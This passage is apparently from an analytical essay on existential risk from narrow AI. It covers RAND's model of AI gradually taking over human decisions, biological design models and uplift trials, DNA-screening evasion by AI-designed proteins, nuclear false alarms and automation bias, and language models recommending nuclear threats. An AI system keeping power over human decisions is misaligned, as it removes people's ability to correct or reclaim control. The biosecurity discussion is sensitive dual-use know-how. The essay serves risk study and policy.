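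The rest of the disagreement is about facts. The Observatory predicts that control is much easier to get than extinction, and that control can lead to extinction. The first claim is plausible, but the bombing of Rotterdam is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The bombing came during a ground invasion by an army that could then occupy the country, and the occupation ended five years later. The example shows that a conqueror can take control without killing many people, but not that anyone can keep control forever, which an existential catastrophe would require.

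It is also a story about a conqueror, and a narrow system can't be one. It could help people who wanted to rule permanently, or it could take over decisions that people gradually stopped making for themselves. RAND has since studied the second possibility. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how people could lose their say without any disaster. (Alvin Moon also worked on the extinction study.)

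The model is about "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence. AI can replace them in decisions, join the groups that decide, or control the agenda by determining which options people see. In the formal end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gave reasons why the loss could be irreversible. The AIs would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and it would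 be very costly to remove AI from so many institutions.

Only the first of those reasons requires an AI that can decide to hold on to power. The other two could apply to quite simple systems. Agenda control doesn't require much breadth either. A program that shortlists job applicants works in one domain and leaves the final choice to a manager, but the manager never meets the applicants it left out.

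One such program is very far from a coalition that decides everything. The model defines that end state and ways to measure how close a society is to it, but it doesn't show that any society is moving toward it. It does show that RAND's researchers take seriously an outcome that their extinction study excluded by design.

### The argument that the danger is human

If people have to supply the objective and the access, perhaps the danger isn't really artificial. If AI designs something to wipe people out, "it will be because humans told it to", according to RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem and What It Portends for the Future* (2026). (The same column warns of accidents with autonomous weapons, which presumably nobody would have ordered.)

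Swoboda and colleagues found similar reasoning in many articles and interviews and turned it into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers a lot here. It includes limited knowledge, bias, recklessness and malice, as well as the failings of organisations and regulators. Slightly shortened, the argument goes:

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
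2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios based on AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Therefore there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

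This argument does not support dismissing the danger of narrow AI. Its supporters say that current and near-future AI, combined with human limitations, is dangerous even without AGI. They tend to add that the harm is more likely to be serious than existential, but this does not rule out existential harm.

Swoboda and colleagues concentrate on the first and last premises. They doubt that human frailty is always necessary. For example, several research groups might each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every mistake and oversight counts as frailty, then any harm from any technology is due to human frailty, and the premise is true but uninformative.

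The fifth premise is the weakest, because the other four could all be true without one kind of work making another unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may have to study the doomsday scenarios to find out which frailties matter most. They also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. Leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that some must be fundamentally wrong, which is a sign that these frailties are hard to overcome.

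The second premise has a gap too. If a catastrophe requires both a reckless person and a powerful tool, removing either one prevents it. Burglary may require greed, for example, but locks are a more practical remedy than curing greed. The argument therefore gives no reason to work only on the person.

### What would change without the tool

There is a way to ask whether a tool poses a risk without first settling who is to blame. Compare the probability of an existential catastrophe in a world that has the tool with the probability in a world that is otherwise as similar as possible but lacks it:

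Δ = P(catastrophe with the tool) − P(catastrophe without the tool)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that some group will try to kill everyone this century. The group would have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without a certain narrow AI system, and a one in 100 chance with it. The system would then raise the overall probability of this catastrophe a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, even though it has no goals and the group is just as malicious in both cases.

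The comparison has to account for what people would use instead. If the group could get the same help from a textbook, removing the system would change little. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that measuring "uplift", the extra capability that AI gives a user, requires an explicit baseline, such as similar users working with conventional tools. They also warn that doing better on an information task doesn't establish that someone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

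Δ can also be negative. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on an effective altruism website, calls something that makes a catastrophe less likely an "existential security factor". A biological model that helped an attacker might also help people develop vaccines, so whether the world would be safer without it depends on the net effect.

The test can mislead when there are several similar tools. If two companies sell equally dangerous systems, removing either one barely changes the risk, so each company could claim that its product is harmless. Removing both in the comparison avoids this problem. The test also doesn't divide responsibility between the group and the system. When a catastrophe needs both, removing either one prevents it, so the whole increase in risk can be attributed to each.

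There is also no natural threshold for how large Δ must be before a tool "poses" an existential risk and isn't merely a minor risk factor, so where to draw the line is a judgement call. Electricity probably has a positive Δ for some kinds of catastrophe, but few people would call it an existential risk. Still, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs Δ to be negligible, and it isn't negligible just because a human gave the order.

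Of RAND's three scenarios, geoengineering is the clearest extinction threat, but AI may add little to it, because people could make the gases without AI. For nuclear war, Δ is close to zero if only extinction counts and RAND is right about the warheads. If an unrecoverable collapse also counts, Δ depends on whether automation makes a war more likely, for instance through false alarms. For pathogens, Δ depends on how much biological models add to what a skilled and malicious person could already do. Vermeer, who opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, recommends restricting the chemicals geoengineering would need, reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would all help whether or not AI was involved.

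## Narrow biological models in human hands

Biological models are the most common example of narrow AI that could do enormous damage. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon doesn't need a general intelligence, just a model with powerful biological capabilities. "A toddler with a gun can still be deadly," it adds. But a gun is ready to use, whereas a model's design is only a genetic sequence that somebody still has to turn into a virus.

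### What protein and genome models do

DNA is a long sequence of four chemical "letters", and a protein is a chain of amino acids, so biologists can write both as text, and developers train models on it. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to the way chatbots learn to predict the next words in a sentence. Its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

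Evo 2 can evaluate existing DNA sequences and write new ones. For instance, it can estimate whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is harmful, and it is right more than 90% of the time. Some protein models, like AlphaFold, only make predictions, while others design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes a model that produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

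Unlike a chatbot, a biological model cannot ask what a request is for or refuse it, because it processes sequences and structures and has no representation of what the user wants. In Müller and Cannon's terms, human purposes lie outside its frame. In one well-known demonstration, researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Chan and colleagues conclude that safeguards for such models have to come mostly from outside the model, through controls on training data, access and DNA manufacture.

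Arc Institute says Evo 2 has a "generalist understanding of the tree of life", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes adaptable biological models like it as general-purpose AI. Both are describing a model that can do many different tasks within biology. Such a model still can't plan a journey, write to a supplier or explain its own designs, so it is narrow in the sense used here.

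### Sixteen working viruses

In September 2025 a team from Stanford and other institutions released the first complete virus genomes designed by a generative model and shown to work in the laboratory. *Science* published the study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll and colleagues, in August 2026. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. Doctors can treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure with phages, and the researchers hoped to design better ones.

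Researchers started from a very small phage called ΦX174, gave Evo models extra training on thousands of similar genomes, and used the models to generate new ones. According to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's progress report from March 2026, 16 of the 285 designs the team tested multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. The success rate was about 6%, even though the genome has just 11 genes.

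The rate is more impressive than it sounds, because a single wrong mutation can make even a simple genome useless. One of the new phages also used a packaging protein from a distant evolutionary branch. Some mixtures of the phages overcame two *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to ΦX174-like phages, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

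The originality of the designs is less clear. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the new phages are more than 90% similar to known ones. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but criticized the team for not comparing its models with explicit baselines. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the models contributed, which makes Δ hard to estimate.

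The study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes. A dangerous human pathogen would probably need several more traits, such as the ability to spread between people, cause severe disease and evade immunity. Chan and colleagues distinguish designing a working organism from designing a hazardous one, and they found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked.

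That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because few responsible scientists would attempt such an experiment. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote a commentary on the phage study, argue that nobody should. Researchers who tried could break national laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. So the public record would probably look about the same whether the models were incapable of this or just untested. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that experts don't have a good sense of how quickly early signs of viral design ability would turn into the full ability.

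### The viruses missing from Evo 2's training data

Arc Institute had anticipated part of this problem. For safety reasons, it left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including people, other animals and plants) out of Evo 2's training data. As intended, this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses, and when testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous ones, the results were "effectively random", according to Arc Institute.

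One advantage of narrow systems is that a developer can remove a dangerous subject from a genome model and still have a very useful model. This is harder with a chatbot trained on much of the internet, where virology appears in thousands of places.

But Arc Institute also released the model openly, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers did so with data on 110 viruses that infect humans. The resulting model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. This shows that leaving data out of the original training doesn't permanently keep a model from gaining such an ability, though identifying variants is far from designing a virus. Scientific American reports that Inglesby and Hanke call the exclusion commendable and say it is an open question how easily, and to what extent,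 further training could undo it.

Most developers have done less than Arc Institute. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In a separate, detailed study of 57 leading tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source.

### From a design to a catastrophe

A design becomes a catastrophe only if a series of other things also happens. A narrow model contributes a lot to some of them and nothing to others:

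| Link | What has to happen | What a narrow model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Somebody chooses or invents a harmful agent | A great deal, in principle: it proposes and ranks candidates |
| Making | Somebody turns the design into a living agent, in sufficient quantity | Little, though unfamiliar designs may be harder for DNA suppliers to recognise |
| Testing | Somebody finds out whether it works | Better candidates, so fewer failures, but no substitute for the experiments |
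| Release | The agent reaches people | Nothing |
| Spread | It passes from person to person and keeps going | Only what the design already contains |
| Failure of response | Vaccines, treatment and isolation don't stop it | Possibly resistance to existing countermeasures, but also help for those who develop new ones |

The probability that a given attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the six links, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have held:

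P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If a model doubles the probability of one of these links, it doubles the probability of the whole chain. But the gain from any one link is limited, because no probability can exceed 100%. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of finding a suitable agent, a perfect design tool can raise their overall chance of success by at most a quarter. This limit matters because nature has already produced many dangerous pathogens, and design isn't the main obstacle for an attacker who would settle for one of those.

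A design tool matters more to somebody who wants an agent worse than anything in nature. It would then mainly add to the scale of the harm, and scale separates an existential disaster from an ordinary one. There is also the least evidence that a tool could help in this way. The phage team could test 285 designs on bacteria and keep the 16 that worked. Nobody can test this way whether a new virus would spread through a human population, so an attacker would have to rely much more on the model's predictions.

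People can intervene at the making stage, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past these checks, and the screening software's developers quickly released patches. The episode shows that a narrow model can weaken a safeguard at a later stage without being used there, and that defenders can respond, at least when they find the weakness first.

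### Is the laboratory the bottleneck?

Sceptics usually argue that the laboratory work is the hard part. Much of the skill of experimental biology is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a procedure many times and can't easily write down. If that is what would-be attackers lack, better designs or instructions won't help them much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots of the time with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work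 or told them which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The chatbots were useful for step-by-step procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. During the study, participants with chatbots came to think less of the chatbots' help, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have been useful.

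The result is slightly less reassuring than it looks from those two percentages. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The chatbot group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot could therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success, but it probably didn't increase that chance fivefold. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

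The evidence that chatbots do help with biology comes mostly from tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of biology problems. Chan and colleagues report that those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. This suggests that chatbots hold some of the practical knowledge that sceptics call tacit, although answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing the experiment. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study by Anthropic in which a chatbot without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found little or no effect.

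These findings are reasonably consistent. AI helps a lot with the informational parts of the work and, so far, much less with the hands-on parts. Sceptics are therefore right about the typical novice in 2025.

The typical novice may not be the person to worry about. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to the trial, argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first. Experts already have the manual skills, so laboratory work limits them less, and a design model might supply what they lack. Chan and colleagues make a related point about groups, which can pool their skills and equipment to turn information into something they can use. They expect states to gain less in relative terms because states can already do so much, but even a modest gain could matter more in a state's hands. There is no comparable trial with experts,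 and Bengio and colleagues list whether AI mainly helps experts or novices as an unresolved question.

### The chatbot as the bigger worry

Except for the toxic molecules and the DNA screening, nearly all the evidence on misuse concerns broad models. This is partly because chatbots are easier to test with volunteers, and partly because that is where companies and governments see the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. More recently, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). The cases show that some people are trying, but not that Claude would have enabled them to succeed where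 they would otherwise have failed.

A broad model can help with steps where a genome model contributes nothing. It can plan the work, explain an error and, increasingly, operate specialised biological tools for a user who couldn't operate them alone. Laboratory work may also stop being a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts that an OpenAI model had written, and they warn that automated laboratories could lower the barrier between digital help and physical results.

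On present evidence, broad models probably do more to increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while narrow models matter more for how bad the worst attack could be. Companies also have more control over a chatbot that runs on their own computers, since they can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. They can do none of this with a genome model that somebody has already downloaded.

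The chatbots in these studies already exist, and they fall well short of general capability. Believing that nobody will ever build strong AI is therefore no reason to be less concerned about what these chatbots can help a competent biologist do.

### Pandemic, global catastrophe or extinction

A serious pandemic could happen without AI, so the question is how much AI adds to the chance of a deliberate or accidental one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and professional forecasters roughly estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold benefit from chatbots. The actual trial found nothing close to that. It is still reasonable to conclude that Δ is positive for serious pandemics, though nobody knows how large it is or how much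 of it defensive uses of AI would offset.

A pandemic worse than any in the past would probably require a pathogen that spreads, kills or resists treatment better than familiar ones. Researchers use biological models to work on these properties, often for good reasons, such as predicting which mutations a vaccine will have to protect against. It is unknown whether the models can be used to combine these properties in a working human pathogen. But the possibility is serious enough to make such models a plausible existential risk factor, because a pandemic of that size would leave humanity less able to deal with other threats.

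There is very little evidence on whether people could use narrow biological models to cause human extinction. RAND could neither establish nor rule out extinction in its pathogen scenario. A better design might make a disease deadlier, but it wouldn't carry the disease to a remote island. No experiment with biological models so far has come close to testing whether extinction is possible.

The most worrying candidate is "mirror bacteria", which don't exist yet. Most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and scientists have considered building bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. Such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment without anyone intending it, so the danger wouldn't depend on someone wanting to kill everyone. In December 2024 a group of scientists called for a moratorium on research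 into mirror life. Estimates suggest that building mirror bacteria may be possible within decades, and AI could speed this up by helping to design their parts. Chan and colleagues note that, for now, the models predict mirror-image molecules poorly because there is hardly any data to train them on.

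## Automation in nuclear warning and weapons systems

Most of the biological routes to catastrophe require someone who wants to do harm, but a nuclear war could start because one side wrongly believed that the other had already attacked. The computer in an early-warning system sorts signals into missile launches and everything else, without goals or any concept of war. If it mistakes another signal for a launch at a bad moment and people believe it, they may respond with a real nuclear attack.

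### From a heat signal to a decision

US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the American warning system in detail after it produced a series of false alerts. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain how a warning would reach the president. The equipment has changed since, but the sequence is still a useful guide:

1. **Sensor data.** Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor. Some minutes later, radars on the ground detect the missile itself.
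2. **Classification.** Computers compare the heat signal with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.
3. **Advice.** Officers at four command posts confer and tell their superiors whether the threat is real.
4. **Decision.** A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile can take less, so the president gets whatever time the earlier steps have left.
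5. **Retaliation.** Nobody can call a ballistic missile back.

The machine handles the first two steps, and people can correct it in the next two. They used to do this constantly. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals and sensor changes, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They raised four of these events to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in the most senior officers, and none to the last kind of conference, which brings in the president.

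The fourth step is weaker in practice than on paper. According to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, exercises and real missile launches have set off emergency conferences that key advisers often didn't hear about in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of the command that would carry out the strike.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

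At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC staff phoned NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analysed the sensor data, and learned that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines.

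*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the rest of the night from declassified documents. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

A faulty 47-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

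Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war.

Ending the alert still took more than half an hour, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The twos reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed software to recognise the error, but it didn't do so immediately, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter.

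### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from new satellites. Ground radars gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30.

Petrov told his story in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", then reported four more missiles. Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer's readings, but he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was never sure he was right, and 30 years later he said the odds had been 50-50.

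He doubted the alert for several reasons. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles. The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so cleanly that he was suspicious. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

Forden and his co-authors think the satellite had detected sunlight. Around the equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light, but that night it had the opposite effect.

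The common claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces at the time were organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on a satellite warning alone. But he didn't know how his superiors would react, and an officer who followed the instructions would have passed the alarm on as genuine.

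### Would automation have removed the check?

Automating the assessment of nuclear warnings would have removed the judgment of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system falsely reported a US missile attack. The system had worked as designed, passed its reliability checks and assigned the warning high confidence. Petrov doubted it partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. The system could not make that inference because it had no information about why countries start wars.

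A rule to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer would have filtered out the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but not the American one of June 1980, when screens showed 2,020 missiles. The Americans caught their error by comparing the display with data from the sensors. That check would have failed in 1983 because the Soviet sensor caused the error.

A rule against believing an attack is real until two different kinds of sensor agree would have worked both times. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a fundamental feature of the American system, and a computer can apply it at least as reliably as a tired officer. But radars detect missiles later than satellites do, so a commander who waits for them has less time to decide. An automatic system could therefore keep the most important check, but somebody would have to design it in and accept the delay. Petrov and the American officers could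 also use evidence that nobody had thought to put in the rules.

### Automation bias

Keeping a person in the process helps only if they are able and willing to reject the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a false alert, or to stop looking for danger because the machine hasn't reported any.

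Podvig finds something like it in the June 1980 alerts. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no good reason why they didn't end the episode much earlier, and concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

The alerts are mixed evidence for automation bias in the strict sense, because the officers concluded that the numbers were false. They still responded because they were following checklists, which covered what to do when missiles appeared on the screen but not what to do if they distrusted the screen. This is not very reassuring, since engines started and an aircraft took off even though hardly anyone believed the warning.

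A false warning from a modern classifier would be harder to recognise than random twos, which look like a fault. A system trained on thousands of real and simulated launches could make a mistake that looks like an attack, with plausible numbers that are consistent across every screen. Podvig imagines officers facing an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of digits. Phoning NORAD might not help them if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment either.

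Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) argue in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that automated components and fail-safes can raise the overall risk if they make a system more complicated, less transparent or easier to trust too much.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that serious false alarms happen at random at an average rate of r per year, and that each has a probability q of getting past everyone and causing a nuclear launch. The chance of at least one such launch in T years is then:

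P = 1 − exp(−rqT)

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume a period of 50 years.

| False alarms per year (r) | Chance that people miss one (q) | Chance of disaster in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | about 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | about 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | about 1% |

In the first row, a serious false alarm occurs every five years, and people fail to recognize one in 200 as false. In the second row, they fail to recognize one in 50, perhaps because they have learned to trust the machine or have less time to check it. No single alarm feels much more dangerous than before, but the chance of disaster more than triples.

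The third row shows the best argument for automation. A better classifier that cuts false alarms to a quarter exactly cancels the fourfold rise in q. If it does so without making people less careful, as in the last row, everyone is much safer.

Better engineering has removed some causes of false alarms. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could never cause a false reading from both angles at once. NORAD stopped sending test messages that looked like attacks, and SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews. In 1981 GAO, the US government's audit office, judged that the American changes should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980 and the one in November 1979, when somebody accidentally fed test data into the live system. But GAO's *Tactical Warning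 and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false events had not stopped.

Nobody knows the value of q. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, which rules out a very high value but little else. With the ten alarms expected in the first two rows, the chance of getting through all 50 years without a launch would be about 95% if q were 0.005 and 82% if it were 0.02, so a clean record is likely in either case.

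The formula also oversimplifies by treating the alarms as independent and equally dangerous. During an international crisis, officers would be more inclined to believe a warning, and military movements would give the sensors more to misread, so r and q could rise together. If a good classifier made false alarms very rare, officers would get less practice at doubting its warnings, so lowering r could raise q.

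### AI in nuclear command and control

Much of what countries do with AI in their nuclear systems is secret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes a rapid integration of AI into nuclear and related weapon systems. According to the paper, this is likely to improve warning and speed up decisions, but also to create vulnerabilities that could raise the risk of accidental escalation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a published American plan for a joint command network in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the network.

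Maas and colleagues found few states with any serious interest in automating the nuclear launch decision itself.

One partial precedent is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained part of the system. Perimeter needed sensors, a rule and a connection to the missiles, but almost no intelligence.

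All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, including one from May 2026 in which the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. By the Pentagon's definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select and authorise its targets, whereas a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it.

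These promises are useful, but they mostly cover the fourth step, the decision. In 1980 and 1983, people made every decision, and the danger came from false alarms from the warning systems. The Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

States might also break the promises under pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automatic launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that an AI arms race would leave everyone less time to decide. They grant that AI might make more rational decisions than people, but warn that it could overlook things people grasp intuitively.

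### Language models as nuclear advisers

AI could also affect the third step, advice. In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to nuclear dilemmas. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. They used 151 scenarios by experts in international relations, half about crises that might escalate and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

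In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these responses recommended a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

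The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not reflect bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

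The team didn't put the same questions to human experts, so it is hard to say how alarming these rates are. The models also had to pick from a fixed list, whereas real advisers can propose talks or ask for more information. The instability is more worrying than the rates, because an officer who asks once gets one confident recommendation and can't tell whether another run would advise the opposite.

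All eight models are general-purpose, so the benchmark is not evidence about narrow AI such as a warning classifier, which doesn't recommend actions. But none of the models is strong AI, and a military could use any of them in its decision chain today.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human operator. Its AI can be very narrow and still kill people, because killing is its task. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems with this ability.

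They doubt that such weapons alone could cause a global catastrophe in the near future, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They discuss an estimate that killing 100,000 people with small drones would cost $40 million. That is frighteningly cheap, but an attacker would need enormous numbers of drones, and states already have nuclear weapons that kill more efficiently. Their production figures predate the mass use of small drones in Ukraine, so supply is probably less of an obstacle now. Even so, a drone swarm is unlikely to pose an existential risk because it has to find its victims one at a time.

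Governments have been slow to regulate these weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to start drafting international rules and gave experts two years to produce a text, but didn't settle whether the rules will be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules midway through the conference. However, Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states of the relevant convention couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

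### Would a nuclear war be existential?

A false alarm that led to a full nuclear exchange would be among the worst events in history. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how that term is defined and on some disputed science.

If only extinction counts as an existential risk, the answer is probably no, as RAND found. Maas and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that humanity would survive even if more than 99.99% of people died. By this definition, automating nuclear warning adds very little existential risk directly, however badly it goes.

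If an unrecoverable collapse also counts as an existential catastrophe, the answer is much less certain. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. By one estimate, American and Chinese maize and wheat production would fall by 20–40% for five years after a war with about 100 weapons, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates. Nobody has good evidence on whether the survivors of a larger war could rebuild, or whether the civilisation they rebuilt would have much worse prospects than the one they lost. Automation that noticeably raised the chance of such a war could therefore be an existential risk in its own right.

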